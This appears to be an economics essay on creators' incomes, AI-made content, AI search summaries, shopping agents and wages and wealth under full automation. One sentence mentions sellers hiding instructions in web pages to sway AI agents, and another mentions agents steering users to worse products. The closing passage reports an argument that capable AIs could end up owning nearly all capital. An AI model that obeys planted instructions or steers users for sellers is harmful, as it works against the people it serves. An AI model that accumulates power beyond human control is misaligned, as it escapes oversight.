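Tax records are better evidence because they cover more kinds of income and the law requires people to declare it. South Korea's tax authority counted 34,806 people whose main business was creating media content in 2024, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Everyone Is Becoming a YouTuber... Average Income Has Surpassed 70 Million Won*. The top 1% declared 18% of the group's income and the top 10% declared 47%, while the bottom half declared 17%.

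But even in tax records, the top earners' share depends on who is counted. *Top 1% of Korean YouTubers dominate 30% of total revenues* (The Korea Times, 2024) reports that the top 1% earned almost 30% of the total in 2022. Figures for the same year in *The Identity of the 'Top 1% Annual Income' Earning 1.1 Billion Won* (The Asia Business Daily) imply only 16%. The second set counts only people whose main source of income is creating content. The older method included anyone who declared even one won from it, which added many very small earners and made the top 1%'s share look larger.

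A tail index is less sensitive to such choices, because small earners hardly affect it. If the top tenth of a group follows a Pareto distribution with tail index a, the top 1% receives 0.1^(1 − 1/a) of the top tenth's income. In the Korean data for 2024 that fraction is 39%, so a is about 1.7.

| Income | Tail index |
|---|---|
| Labor income, median of country surveys | 3.35 |
| Brand payments through CreatorIQ, 2025 | 1.9 |
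| Korean creators' declared income, 2024 | 1.7 |
| Capital income, median of country surveys | 1.46 |
| Payments to the top 10,000 Twitch streamers | 1.4 |

Income in all three groups of creators is distributed more like capital income than labor income. The main comparison by Strauss and colleagues therefore holds up in other data, although their exponents near 2 were poor evidence for it.

### What a typical creator earns, and who pays

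No reliable figure exists for the median creator's income, partly because people disagree about who counts as a creator. The marketing agency NeoReach estimates that there are more than 127 million active creators (Tubefilter's *The creator economy is still growing year-over-year* (2025)). Most of them probably earn only supplementary income, as the UBS economist Paul Donovan says in Fortune (2026). Of the Twitch streamers who earned anything in 2021, the vast majority had made less than $120 by October, according to Axios' *The creator economy is failing to spread the wealth* (2021).

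Surveys of more established creators find higher incomes. In a 2026 survey by the Influencer Marketing Factory, an agency, 48.7% earned under $10,000 a year and 5.7% earned $100,000 or more, so the median was only slightly above $10,000 (Everything-PR's *Creator Pay Concentration Index* (2026)). CreatorIQ's survey of 300 creators found an average of $44,293, with 11% earning six figures. Roughly half of those 300 were full-time creators and all had more than 5,000 followers, so they are not typical.

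An industry group, the Interactive Advertising Bureau, counts 1.5 million full-time equivalent creators in the United States, up from 200,000 in 2020. But EMARKETER's *How tariffs and economic uncertainty could impact the creator economy* reports that the bureau defines them by income ($66,622, the national average wage) rather than hours. Someone who works 60 hours a week on videos and earns $30,000 isn't a full-time creator by this definition.

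Creators appear to earn more from brands than from platforms. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining creator economy*, puts brand deals at about 70% of creators' income, while Bonenkamp gives 59% for sponsorship and 24.4% for platform payments. Neither estimate has a clear original source, so the ranking of brands above platforms is more credible than the exact shares. If that ranking is right, most creators are in effect selling their audience's attention to advertisers, and their income depends on companies' marketing budgets as well as on the platforms' algorithms.

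### Creators and professionals

Korean tax data allow a rough comparison with credentialed work. The Asia Business Daily's *Accountants Earn 120 Million Won on Average* lists the average business income of self-employed professionals in 2024.

| Group | Average income, million won |
|---|---|
| Accountants | 122 |
| Lawyers | 106 |
| Tax accountants | 82 |
| Patent attorneys | 80 |
| Media creators | 71 |
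| Customs brokers | 60 |
| Architects | 30 |

The creators' average of 71 million won (about $52,000) may overstate how well they do compared with the professionals, because it covers all the income they declared, while the professionals' figures cover only income from their practices. For 2022, The Asia Business Daily's *Top 10% of YouTubers and BJs Earn Over 300 Million KRW Annually* puts the creators' average at 75 million won, while the count by main source of income puts it at 33 million. The lower figure would put creators near the architects. The professionals' figures leave out salaried staff, so they don't show what most accountants or lawyers earn.

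Average creator income is misleading because few creators earn that much. The bottom half of Korean creators averaged 25 million won in 2024. The average full-time employee in Korea earned 43.56 million won in 2023, according to *Who's really making a living from fame in Korea?*.

Suppose creators earned $76,950 on average, the same as the median market research analyst, and their incomes followed a Pareto distribution with an index of 1.7. The median creator would earn about $48,000, and 78% of creators would earn less than the median analyst. Because success depends partly on luck, as it did in the music experiment, creators could not know in advance whether they would earn more or less than the analyst.

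Creators' income is also less stable from month to month. When CreatorIQ asked creators for the biggest barrier to growing their business, 18% named changes in platforms' algorithms and 17% named a lack of regular brand deals. An employed analyst bears little of this risk because the salary arrives even when clients order few reports.

### How much of it is pay for work

High concentration doesn't prove that audience income is a return on an asset. A tail index describes how income is distributed at the top, whatever its source. An opera star can earn a hundred times as much as a chorus singer even though both are paid only for singing. Official categories are also a poor guide, as they are for the labor share, because the surveys that de Vries and Toda use count self-employment profits as labor income but royalties as capital income.

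A typical creator's income is probably all payment for work. CreatorIQ's survey respondents averaged $44,293 a year, which would pay for 23 hours of work a week at the analyst's $37 an hour. A creator who earns that much working full-time makes less per hour than the analyst, which leaves nothing as a return on the audience. Some of the income also pays for other people's work, since 62% of the creators surveyed have employees, use freelancers, or outsource tasks such as editing.

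Pay for ordinary work is a small part of top creators' income. Assuming every Korean creator works full-time, any earnings above the average employee's 43.56 million won can be counted as a return on something other than ordinary labor. That return made up at least 52% of all creators' income in 2024, and more than three-quarters of it went to the top tenth of creators. If the threshold is instead the self-employed accountant's 122 million won, the return made up at least 30% of all creators' income.

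Only part of that extra income is a return on an audience. Some of it rewards rare talent, which a creator would keep after losing every follower. Some compensates for the risk of failure, which is hard to see in the tax records because people who tried and gave up don't appear in them. Separating these parts would require data on what creators earn after they lose an audience or move to a new platform, which Strauss and colleagues say they don't have.

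## What AI-made content and AI assistants do to audience owners

AI could raise or lower the value of an audience. It makes content cheap to produce, so more works compete for attention, and newcomers struggle to win the loyal readers that established creators already have. But AI systems also answer questions, rank posts and choose products, and the more they do this, the less a creator's followers are worth.

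### More works for the same attention

Suppose people spend 1,000 hours a month on 100 works, an average of 10 hours each. If the number of works rises to 1,000, the average falls to one hour. But a creator whose fans always spend 100 hours a month on their work keeps those hours. The average for the other works falls from 9.1 hours to 0.9, so the creator goes from getting 11 times that average to 111 times.

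The creator still has only 100 hours of attention to sell and earns more only if somebody pays more per hour. Existing advertisers have no reason to, since the total supply of attention is still 1,000 hours. The price rises if the people behind the 900 new works also want to advertise to the creator's fans.

Audience size also affects who can profit from cheap production. With an agent and a human checker, a weekly market report would cost the trade newsletter about $12,300 a year. It could cover that with 124 new subscriptions at $100, equal to one in 400 of its 50,000 readers. With an analyst instead, it would need 770. A newcomer with the same agent would also need 124 subscribers, but would first have to build an audience. If 2% of readers paid, as at the newsletter, it would need 6,200 readers.

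This advantage shrinks if loyal readers try the new works. Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Generative AI as a Non-Convex Supply Shock*, model a market in which content costs almost nothing to make, but the volume of it makes good work harder to find. Some producers leave, some use AI and some continue without it, and little mid-quality work remains.

### A website that let in AI images

Good evidence on how AI-made work changes a market comes from a large stock-image website. In *Generative AI in Equilibrium*, Goldberg and Lam (2025) studied 1,841 search keywords on the site, covering 3.3 million images by 62,000 artists. In December 2022 the site announced that it would accept AI images if artists labeled them, and the policy took effect six months later. Because the site still banned AI images that show real brands, Goldberg and Lam compared changes under ordinary keywords, such as "tennis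 ball", with changes under brand names, such as "Starbucks".

The table shows the effects from the seventh month after the announcement, converted from logarithms to percentages.

| Monthly measure | All images | Images made without AI |
|---|---|---|
| New images | +119% | −20% |
| Active artists | +88% | −22% |
| Sales | +48% | −32% |

Waikar (2025), in *When AI-Generated Art Enters the Market, Consumers Win — and Artists Lose*, reports smaller increases of 78% for images and 39% for sales, but those figures are the logarithms misread as percentages.

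Total sales grew, so attention in this market was not fixed, but the number of artists grew faster. The site charges the same price for every image and pays artists 33% of it. Suppose 100 artists sell 1,000 images at $3 each. The site keeps about $2,000 and the artists average $10. If sales then grow by 48% and the number of artists by 88%, the site's income rises by 48% to $2,960, while the average artist's falls by 21% to $7.87.

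The number of artists working without AI fell by 22% and their total sales fell by more, so those who continued sold roughly 12% fewer images each. Some of the 22% may have switched to AI instead of leaving. Others seem to have left before AI images arrived, because the number of artists was already falling in the six months after the announcement. Those who left tended to make lower-quality images, as measured by a model's sales predictions.

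Specializing did not protect artists. AI images entered small markets for unusual images more heavily than large ones, and in some of these small markets they made up almost all production. Pictures of people were slightly less affected, perhaps because the site requires a legal release for anyone whose likeness appears.

Buyers on this site search by subject, so the audience belongs to the site, and few of the artists are likely to have one of their own. The study is therefore a better guide to what happens to creators without loyal followers than to those with them. It also doesn't measure revenue directly, and counts an image as sold if anyone has ever bought it.

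### AI music: many uploads, few listeners

On music services, the gap between what people produce with AI and what others want to hear is much larger. The French streaming service Deezer has used software to detect AI-made tracks since early 2025. The table combines figures from Music In Africa's *AI-generated music now makes up a third of daily uploads to Deezer* and *Deezer ramps up fight against AI music fraud*, and from a company announcement, *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (Wendel, 2026).

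| Date | AI tracks per day | Share of new tracks | Share of all streams |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | Over 50,000 | 34% | About 0.5% |
| January 2026 | 60,000 | 39% | 1–3% |
| October 2026 | Nearly 90,000 | Over 50% on peak days | 1–3% |

Much of this listening is done by bots, which people use to collect royalties on tracks they upload. Deezer found that up to 85% of streams of AI tracks in 2025 were fraudulent, compared with 8% of all streams. If 85% of AI-track streams are still fraudulent, people's listening to AI tracks makes up only 0.15% to 0.45% of all streams. The same calculation for November 2025, when Deezer put the fraudulent share at up to 70%, gives 0.15%. Real listening may therefore have grown much less than the table suggests.

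But these figures understate how much people like AI music. New tracks compete with decades of older songs, so a day's uploads would get few streams even without AI. A fair comparison would be between new AI tracks and new human ones. Deezer also excludes AI tracks from its recommendations and playlists, which keeps most listeners from finding them. And the company has a financial interest in the subject, because it sells its detection software.

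Wendel also cites an estimate from a study for CISAC, a federation of authors' societies, that AI could put nearly 25% of creators' revenue at risk by 2028. On Deezer, at least, AI music still takes a much smaller share than that, partly because the company withholds royalties on the fraudulent streams it detects.

### Do audiences mind?

Most people surveyed about AI music are wary of it. Wendel's *Deezer-Ipsos Survey* (2026) of 9,000 people in eight countries found that 80% want AI music labeled, and 41% of those who use streaming services would like to filter out fully AI-made tracks. A survey by the data company Luminate found that interest in AI music fell between May and November, though about a third of people were indifferent, according to Michigan Public's *AI music is flooding streaming platforms* (2026).

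People's behavior is less consistent. In the Deezer survey, 74% of streaming users thought their playlists contained no fully AI-made music. Yet among 53,000 people who joined Deezer from other services in October 2026, 57% had at least one such track in their playlists. In an earlier test with two AI songs and one human song, 97% of participants couldn't tell which was which. A preference for human musicians can raise their income only if listeners know who made the music, so the effect depends on labels.

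Labels may not deter people from buying AI content when they only want something that serves a purpose. The stock image site labeled its AI pictures, and customers bought them anyway. Someone who needs a picture of a tennis ball probably cares less about who made it than a fan cares about who wrote a song. Readers of market reports are more like the person buying the picture, unless they rely on a particular writer's judgment.

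### Owned and rented audiences

Spotify removed more than 50 million AI and spam tracks from its recommendations in a year and deleted over 75 million spam tracks altogether (McNeal, 2026, *Spotify’s war on AI slop has already wiped tens of millions*). Deezer plans to delete tracks that are linked to fraud or that nobody has played for months (Belfiore, 2026, *Deezer : plus de la moitié des titres soumis chaque jour*). These decisions help human musicians, but they also show how much a musician's reach depends on the platform, which could promote AI music instead if that became more profitable.

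Creators don't fully own the audience they build on a platform, because the platform can cut their reach at any time, for example to make room for AI-made posts, and they can't take their followers elsewhere.

An email list is closer to an owned audience, because the writer can move the addresses to a different mail service. A paid subscription is stronger still, because the reader has already decided to pay and the income doesn't depend on ad views.

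But even an owned audience needs new members. Suppose 10,000 of the trade newsletter's 50,000 readers leave every year, and the 10,000 who replace them all find it through a search engine. The writer owns the list but depends on the search engine to keep it from shrinking. How much AI affects such a newsletter depends on how AI changes search.

### What AI answers do to publishers' visits

Google now shows an AI-written summary, called an AI Overview, above or among the results of some searches. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026) finds that users clicked on a search result in 8% of visits to pages with an Overview and 15% of visits to pages without one. About 18% of searches in the study, which used search pages collected in April 2025, produced an Overview. The comparison doesn't prove that Overviews reduce clicks, since Google may show them mostly for simple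 questions that a short answer can settle.

Agarwal and Sen solved this problem with a randomized experiment. In early 2026, they recruited people to install a browser extension that recorded their searches for two weeks. For a randomly chosen group, the extension also removed the Overviews. PPC Land reports a sample of 1,065 desktop Chrome users.

When an Overview appeared, clicks on ordinary results fell by 39.8%, and searches that led to no click rose by 34.5%. The loss came mainly from Overviews at the top of the page. Links inside the Overviews drew about 8% of all clicks, which made up for little of the loss. Visitors who clicked through stayed no longer on publishers' sites than visitors in the group without Overviews.

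The 39.8% applies only to searches that show an Overview. If 18% of searches do, and they would otherwise bring as many clicks as other searches, publishers lose about 7% of their visits from Google. A site that mostly answers factual questions could lose much more. But even if every search showed an Overview, the loss would be about 40%. Bandara, Gore and colleagues (2026), in *Towards an Agent-First Web*, repeat reports from publishers of declines of 70–80%, which Overviews alone could not explain. (Some readers may have stopped using search engines and gone to chatbots instead.)

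In the worst case, all of the trade newsletter's new readers come from searches with Overviews, and it gains about 6,000 a year instead of 10,000. The list falls to 46,000 after one year and eventually settles at 30,000, when the fifth of readers who leave each year equals the 6,000 who join. If the share who pay stays the same, subscription income will by then have dropped from $100,000 to $60,000. Agarwal and Sen likewise point out that a lost visit costs a publisher more than one page's ad revenue, since some visitors would have become subscribers.

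Clicks on sponsored links stayed the same, so the experiment shows a loss to publishers but no immediate gain or loss in ad clicks for Google. Users didn't report that searching had become better or easier. Google may still benefit if Overviews keep people from switching to a rival's chatbot, but a two-week experiment can't measure that.

### Blocking and charging AI companies

Publishers can try to charge AI companies for their work. Bandara and colleagues report that in July 2025 Cloudflare, a company that handles over 16% of internet traffic, began blocking AI companies' crawlers (programs that collect web pages) unless a site allows them. It also introduced a way for sites to charge per page. In mid-2025, Anthropic's crawler collected 73,000 pages for every visitor Anthropic sent to a website. At a tenth of a cent per page, those pages would bring in $73, far more than most sites earn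 from one visitor.

Publishers can charge AI companies a high price only for information the companies can't get elsewhere. If 20 sites report the same sales figures, a site that blocks Google's crawler loses the licensing fee, and Google's AI Overview still appears. Agarwal and Sen expect large publishers to negotiate licenses more successfully than small ones. They also warn that publishers who live on licensing payments could become heavily dependent on Google.

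### A model of readers who can ask AI instead

Liu and Zhu (2026), in *AI Information Synthesis and Content Polarization*, model what happens to publishers, newsletter writers and other content producers as AI answers become more reliable. Each producer divides limited space between general information, which every reader values, and specialized information, which interests some readers more than others. Each reader chooses either one producer or a free AI. The AI's reliability is the probability that it gives the truth. Otherwise it gives a useless answer, and readers can't tell which they got.

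As with competing AI models, the reader's next-best alternative limits what a producer can charge. If a newsletter is worth $100 to a reader and the best rival newsletter is worth $40, its producer can charge $60. A free AI assistant worth $30 to the reader doesn't change that price, but one worth $55 lowers it to $45, even though the reader never uses it.

The table works through the model for two producers with opposite specialties, whose readers care equally about general and specialized information.

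| AI's reliability | Readers who use AI | General share of content | Each producer's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 15% | None | 71% | 100 |
| 42% | None | 71% | 50 |
| 61% | Half | 55% | 9 |

By the time the first reader switches to AI, producers have already lost half their profit because they had to cut prices to keep everyone. The first readers to switch are those whose interests match neither producer's specialty well. These readers mainly wanted general information, so once they leave, each producer devotes more of its content to the specialty its remaining readers prefer. At 61% reliability, each producer still has half its readers but only 9% of its profit.

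This is a strong objection to the idea that abundant content makes loyal audiences more valuable. In the first example, the creator's 100 hours were safe because fans had no good substitute, but in Liu and Zhu's model even the most loyal readers have a good substitute, which limits what they will pay.

The exact numbers depend on the strong assumptions that the AI is free, readers use only one source, and producers can charge each reader a different price. The model also assumes that readers value information only because it helps them make decisions. But someone who reads a newsletter for the writer's humor, or to discuss it with colleagues, won't get the same thing from an AI answer. The model therefore fits market reports better than music or comedy. AI use for news is still limited. Liu and Zhu cite a survey in which 10% of consumers worldwide got news from chatbots, up from 7% a year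 earlier.

In an extension of the model, the AI learns from what producers publish. Producers then have a reason to publish less general information even before any reader leaves, because doing so makes the competing AI worse. For example, a newsletter might send its market figures only to subscribers instead of posting them publicly.

### When agents do the choosing

An AI Overview leaves the decision to a person, but an agent that buys things can also make the decision. In *Who Are We Recommending To?*, Abdollahpouri, Kretschman and colleagues (2026), who work at Spotify, expect people to delegate most when they can state exactly what they want, when an agent can check whether it has met the request, and when a mistake would do little harm.

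| Decision | How much people would delegate |
|---|---|
| Reorder the usual printer paper | All of it |
| Choose a family health insurance plan | A medium to high amount |
| Prepare a morning briefing on AI policy | A medium amount |
| Decide what to watch tonight | Little |
| Plan a honeymoon | Very little |

These are only predictions, and Spotify would benefit if people kept choosing their own entertainment. But the reasoning is plausible and implies that agents threaten some audiences much more than others. A musician's fans want to hear the music themselves. The trade newsletter is more like the morning briefing, because a busy manager may let an agent read it and pass on two sentences.

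Subscriptions would hold up better than advertising in that case. If the manager's agent needs a subscription to read the newsletter, the writer still earns $100 a year. But an advertiser pays to reach a person, and Abdollahpouri and colleagues expect sponsored placements to lose their effect when no human sees them. Since most creators appear to earn more from brands than from other sources, agents could reduce their income even if their fans remain loyal.

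Suppose a software company pays $2,000 for an ad in the newsletter. The ad leads 200 readers to buy the company's product, which brings in $3,000 and leaves the company $1,000 after the cost of the ad. If half of those readers later let agents choose their software, and the agents ignore ads, the ad brings in only $1,500, and the newsletter can't charge more than that. If the agents still choose the product for the other 100 readers, and the agents' supplier charges the company $10 per sale, the supplier collects $1,000, compared with at most $1,500 for the newsletter.

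This requires the supplier to sell placement. If agents pick the product that best fits their users' instructions, sellers have to compete on price and quality, and buyers benefit. A supplier that takes commissions also risks losing users to one that doesn't, although users may not notice when their agent steers them to a worse product. Sellers may try to influence agents without paying anyone, for example by exaggerating product descriptions or hiding instructions in web pages.

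Creators can still influence a purchase before the agent starts work. Someone who trusts a newsletter writer may tell an agent to buy whatever the writer recommends. This helps most when people seek out a creator's judgment by name, and does little for creators whose audience only comes across them in a feed.

### Which audience owners gain

The best evidence of a gain so far is for platforms. The stock image site sold more after it let in AI images, while the average artist sold less. The site gained because buyers came for pictures and didn't need any particular artist. Not every platform benefits this way. Music services have to spend money to detect AI tracks and remove fraudulent streams, and nothing in Deezer's figures suggests that AI music has brought in new listeners.

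AI companies could gain more than platforms do if people let agents choose what they read and buy. But rivals offer similar models, so a company with a good one also has to be the first place people go. Google already is, which makes it both a platform and an AI company, and its AI Overviews affect publishers mainly when Google puts them at the top of the page. A company without such a position would have to attract users first, as any creator does.

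The evidence suggests only that individual creators may keep their income and save on production costs if their readers pay them directly and want something an AI can't supply. It doesn't show that these creators gain the income credentialed workers lose. An analyst who starts a newsletter after losing work to an AI agent has the same cheap tools as everyone else, no established readers, and fewer visitors from search than a newcomer would have had a few years ago.

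## Wages and wealth if machines could do nearly all work

In the task model, workers' pay depends on tasks that machines can't do yet. In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) works out what workers would earn if no such tasks were left. Restrepo defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as knowing how to do every kind of valuable work with computers. Computers wouldn't necessarily do all of it, because some work might not be worth the computing it requires.

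For each kind of work,

amount done = human work + computing used / α

Here α is the computing it takes to replace one unit of human work. Restrepo assumes that α eventually becomes finite for every kind of work, and that the supply of computing is limited at any moment but grows without end. For physical work, "computing" includes energy. Restrepo thinks the first assumption holds even for a therapist's work, because a system that knows the patient perfectly and never gets tired could make up for lacking a human touch. In that case α would be very high but still finite.

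### Bottlenecks and supplementary work

Some work is a bottleneck, which means the economy can't keep growing unless people or machines do more and more of it, or its price rises without limit. Restrepo's examples include producing energy, feeding people, delivering goods and advancing science. Other work is supplementary, which means the economy can keep growing while the amount of that work stays the same and its price stays limited. This might be true of crafts, hospitality, customer support, the work of judges and academic economics.

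Machines end up doing every kind of bottleneck work, though people may work alongside them. If energy production were left to people while machines did everything else, the machines' output would keep growing but the energy supply would not. Energy would get more expensive until it paid to use computing to produce it too. Supplementary work never gets that expensive, so some of it may stay with people.

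From then on, a worker adds exactly as much to output as the computing that could replace them. In the simplest case,

output = A × (Q + H)

where Q is computing, H is human work measured by the computing needed to replace it, and A is output per unit of computing. The labor share is H/(Q + H). The table sets A and H to 1.

| Computing | Output | Labor share | Wage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q = H | 2 | 50% | 1 |
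| Q = 9H | 10 | 10% | 1 |
| Q = 99H | 100 | 1% | 1 |

The wage stays the same because each worker still saves the same amount of computing, so labor's share of income can fall almost to zero without anyone taking a pay cut.

### What sets a person's pay

People earn the most by doing the work that would take the most computing to replace. In the market research example, an agent replaced an analyst's report writing for about $1.50 an hour. If replacing the analyst in client meetings costs $60 an hour, the analyst can earn $60 an hour by doing only meetings. If agents can later run the same meetings for $10 an hour, and the analyst can't do anything harder, the analyst's pay falls to $10. Supplementary work that stays with people pays less than the cost of automating it, since otherwise firms would automate it.

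Better AI doesn't lower real pay if it improves evenly across all tasks. If AI needs half as much computing for every task, an hour of human work saves half as much computing, but everything people buy also takes half as much computing to make. If AI needs half as much computing only for analysts' work, most prices stay the same and analysts lose almost half their real pay.

In this limit, a degree does not raise pay by itself. If all work is a bottleneck, a surgeon who takes three times as much computing to replace as a cleaner earns three times the cleaner's pay, and an analyst who takes a third as much computing as the cleaner earns a third of the cleaner's pay. Licenses could change this, but Restrepo assumes competitive markets without them.

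Wages can also grow if computers do scientific research. Restrepo's equations imply that if computing grows by 10% a year, technology and wages might grow by 5% and output by 15%. The 5% depends on how quickly new ideas get harder to find. Labor's share of income would still shrink by about a tenth each year.

### Are workers better off?

Restrepo proves that total wages can't end up lower than they were before AGI. If they did, some workers could set up a zone without AI, produce what they used to, and raise the economy's total output. In a competitive economy no such opportunity goes unused, so workers together must already earn at least what they did before AGI. The proof covers only total wages, so wages in individual professions can still fall.

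In *Discussion*, the published comment on the paper, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) are much less sure that workers gain. Restrepo's proof starts from an economy without automation by computers, but today's workers already use a lot of software. If a worker would earn $100 a day without computers and earns $150 with today's software, the proof rules out a wage below $100 but not a fall from $150 to $110.

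Land and minerals cause another problem. A zone without AI needs farmland, and data centers and power plants may bid up its price. Restrepo replies that even then, the total of wages and income from land wouldn't fall. But a worker who rents could still be worse off, because the income from land goes to its owners.

Thompson and colleagues also doubt that computing can replace work whose value comes from a human doing it. People watch athletes partly because of the struggle, so a robot that runs faster isn't a better sprinter in that sense. But they concede that this hardly affects the result on growth, because the economy can grow without limit as long as machines can do enough kinds of work to sustain growth by themselves.

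How a profession gets to this point depends on whether computing power is scarce. If it is scarce, firms automate each task only when they have enough computing power to do so, so pay changes gradually and total wages keep rising. If it is plentiful, firms automate a task as soon as AI can do it. A profession's pay then falls suddenly when AI can do the last of its tasks, because that pay included a premium for being the only way to get the work done. The premium may be large until then, so high pay doesn't prove that a profession is safe.

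### Why the limit gives no date

The table of Q and H is the same whether computing reaches 99H in 2040 or in 2400. Estimating the date requires knowing how much computing it takes to replace a person and how fast the supply of computing grows. Restrepo assumes both rather than estimating them.

Restrepo cites a 2023 estimate that the world's computers could perform around 10^21 operations per second, and estimates of 10^16 to 10^18 for a human brain. If replacing a person took as much computing as a brain, matching eight billion people would take 80,000 to 8 million times the 2023 capacity, or 16 to 23 doublings. That would take 16 to 23 years if capacity doubled every year, and 49 to 69 years if it doubled every three years.

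Even this range is too narrow, because the computing done by a human brain is a poor measure of the computing a job requires. An agent can write a market report without simulating an analyst's brain, and a robot plumber might need more computing than a human plumber's brain does.

Thompson and colleagues think the supply of computing deserves far more attention than the limiting case. Yearly gains in microprocessor performance fell from 52% in 1994–2003 to 4% in 2015–2018. Between 2014 and 2023, better algorithms made language models 22,000 times more efficient, while better hardware made them 45 times more efficient, but algorithms eventually reach theoretical limits too. If both kinds of progress stopped, twice the computing would cost twice as much. They cite a 2024 study that projects people will stay cheaper than computer vision at many tasks for decades, even if automation costs halve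 every year. The study predates today's agents, and quality-adjusted AI prices have fallen since 2024 with no sign of a slowdown so far.

### When extra capital stops raising wages

Restrepo's result concerns capital's share of income and gives little information about who receives it. *Capital in the 22nd Century*, a December 2025 essay by the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, addresses that question. It starts from Thomas Piketty's 2013 argument that wealth concentrates over generations because the rich save more and earn higher returns. Trammell and Patel think Piketty was wrong about the past but will probably be right about a world of full automation.

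Until now, capital has needed workers. A third hammer is of little use to someone with two hands, so when the rich accumulate more hammers, the return on each falls and workers become more valuable. This no longer happens if machines can fully substitute for workers. The table gives invented figures for an economy that doubles its capital from 100 to 200.

| Situation | Return on capital | Capital income | Wages | Labor share |
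|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before doubling | 10% | 10 | 20 | 67% |
| After doubling, if capital needs workers | 4% | 8 | 28 | 78% |
| After doubling, if capital can replace workers | 10% | 20 | 20 | 50% |

In the second row, owners as a group lose from their own saving and workers gain. In the third, owners keep all the gain. Most estimates of the elasticity of substitution, including a review of 77 studies that Trammell and Patel cite, put the past economy in the second row.

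They define full automation to mean that every product has a machine-made version or close substitute and that capital is abundant. In a note added in January 2026, they stress that people might still work in such a world, perhaps for very high wages. Their conclusion is about relative incomes. They don't predict when full automation will happen, but they cite a 2023 survey in which 2,778 AI researchers gave, on average, a 25% chance that machines could do all human work by 2058. The survey was done before AI agents could finish long tasks.

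### Saving, private companies and inheritance

Once nearly all income comes from capital, small differences between owners compound. Two families might each start with $100,000 and earn a 10% return. If one saves four-fifths of its capital income and the other a fifth, their wealth grows by 8% and 2% a year. After 30 years the first has just over $1 million and the second has $181,000. In the past, the first family's saving would have raised the second family's wages, but it doesn't in a fully automated economy.

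If the second family also earns only 5%, because the best investments are closed to it, it ends up with $135,000. Trammell and Patel expect such barriers to last. The share of US corporate capital in private companies has risen from 8% to 19% since 2000, partly because outsiders find it hard to judge what a company's technology is worth. Anthropic's stock market listing lets small investors buy shares in one of these companies, but only after most of its rise to an expected value of $1.8 trillion or more. Trammell and Patel acknowledge that AI could also make private companies easier to value.

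Founders of new companies have often become richer than families with old fortunes. If AI systems start the companies instead, this source of turnover disappears, and wealth depends mainly on how much people inherit and how little of it they spend. Similarly, poor countries have grown quickly by giving their workers better equipment, but they can't grow this way if the equipment needs no workers.

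Moll, Rachel and Restrepo (2022) also connect automation with the distribution of wealth. Wossnig (2026) explains in *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* that the link is a gap between returns that generalizes Piketty's gap between the return on capital and economic growth. Random growth of fortunes then determines how unequal wealth is at the top.

A simplified version of random growth works like this. Each family's wealth grows faster than the economy until something, such as a reckless heir, sends the family back to the start. The resulting distribution has

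tail index = yearly chance of starting over / extra growth per year

With a 3% chance of starting over and 2% extra growth, the index is 1.5 and the top 1% own 22% of all wealth. If automation raises the extra growth to 2.5%, the index falls to 1.2 and the top 1% own 46%. If extra growth exceeds 3%, concentration keeps increasing forever, which is the outcome Trammell and Patel fear. Family trusts that stop heirs from spending could have the same effect by lowering the chance of starting over.

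But a higher return would take decades to show up fully in the wealth distribution. If a fortune has a 3% chance of starting over each year, it grows for an average of 33 years before it does.

### Will people still pay for people?

In *AI and the Human Condition* (Stratechery, 2026), Ben Thompson replies to Trammell and Patel that humans will want things from other humans even when machines can make them. He expects AI art to make human art more valuable, and thinks podcasts and essays will survive because people like to gather around a person. AI gives everyone who asks a different answer, so they have nothing to share. Thompson also points out that farming employed 81% of American workers in 1810 and 1% two centuries later, while people moved into jobs nobody could have imagined.

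The history of farming is weaker evidence than it looks, because in Restrepo's model machines can do the new jobs too. The argument that people value things because humans made them is stronger, since machines by definition can't make such things. If people always spent a tenth of their income on things made by humans, the labor share could never fall below 10%. With Q = 99H, the wage would be 11 instead of 1.

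According to Mowshowitz's reply, *Dos Capital*, Patel has answered that sports and restaurants wouldn't hold back the construction of a Dyson sphere (a hypothetical structure that captures a star's energy). That may be true of growth, but a society could build the sphere and still spend a tenth of its income in restaurants.

A better answer, from Trammell and Patel's January notes, is that human-made products keep the labor share up only if people spend a larger share of their money on them as machine-made ones become cheap. If most diners are happy with a robot chef once the meal costs a tenth as much, the few who insist on a human won't raise the labor share much. Nobody knows how people would choose. Buyers on the stock-image site chose the AI pictures, but listeners seem far more reluctant to accept AI music.

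Even if people kept preferring human work, most credentialed workers would gain little. A client who wants an accurate market report has little reason to care who wrote it. Thompson's examples, podcasts and newsletters, let one person serve a huge audience, and in the Korean tax data the top tenth of such people earned almost half of the group's income. Nursing, teaching and hospitality would spread income among far more workers, because each worker can look after only a few people at a time.

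### Would anyone pay for all that computing?

In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, Albrecht (2026) finds it plausible that AI will raise capital's share of income but sees no good reason to expect it to reach 100%. The share might rise from 30% to 70% and then level off. For it to reach 100%, capital must keep growing faster than labor forever, and investors will fund that growth only if the return never falls below what they require.

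AI hardware may have to earn a lot each year to be worth buying. If chips lose 30% of their value each year and investors want a 3% annual return for waiting, a $10,000 chip must earn $3,300 a year. If extra chips eventually earn less than that, perhaps because land or energy runs short, investors stop adding to the stock. If this happens at Q = 4H, the labor share settles at 20%.

The 30% depreciation is less of an obstacle than Albrecht suggests. A chip loses value largely because next year's chips do more for the same money. If the computing power of a $10,000 chip costs $7,000 a year later, the chip's owner has lost $3,000, but $10,000 now buys 43% more computing. The supply of computing can therefore keep growing even if investors never increase their spending.

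Albrecht also writes that labor becomes worthless if machines are perfect substitutes for people. The Q + H example contradicts this, because machines and people are perfect substitutes there, yet the wage stays at 1 and labor gets half of all income when Q = H. So Albrecht's other condition, endless growth in capital, which Restrepo assumes, matters even more than Albrecht implies.

### Would the owners still be people?

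Mowshowitz agrees that extreme inequality follows from Trammell and Patel's premises but doesn't believe the premises. Those premises are that humans keep control of AI systems that far surpass them, that humans, not AIs, own the capital, and that everyone respects property rights on any scale. Mowshowitz expects that if AIs could own property, they would end up with nearly all of it because they would invest better. Ben Thompson finds it odd that AI could become so capable and still obey today's property laws.

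Trammell and Patel don't really answer this objection. They say they only want to trace what follows from Piketty's model in a world of capital-driven growth. The objection also weakens the claim that asset owners are the winners, because shares have value only as long as others honor them. In the most extreme scenarios, shareholders may be no safer than workers.

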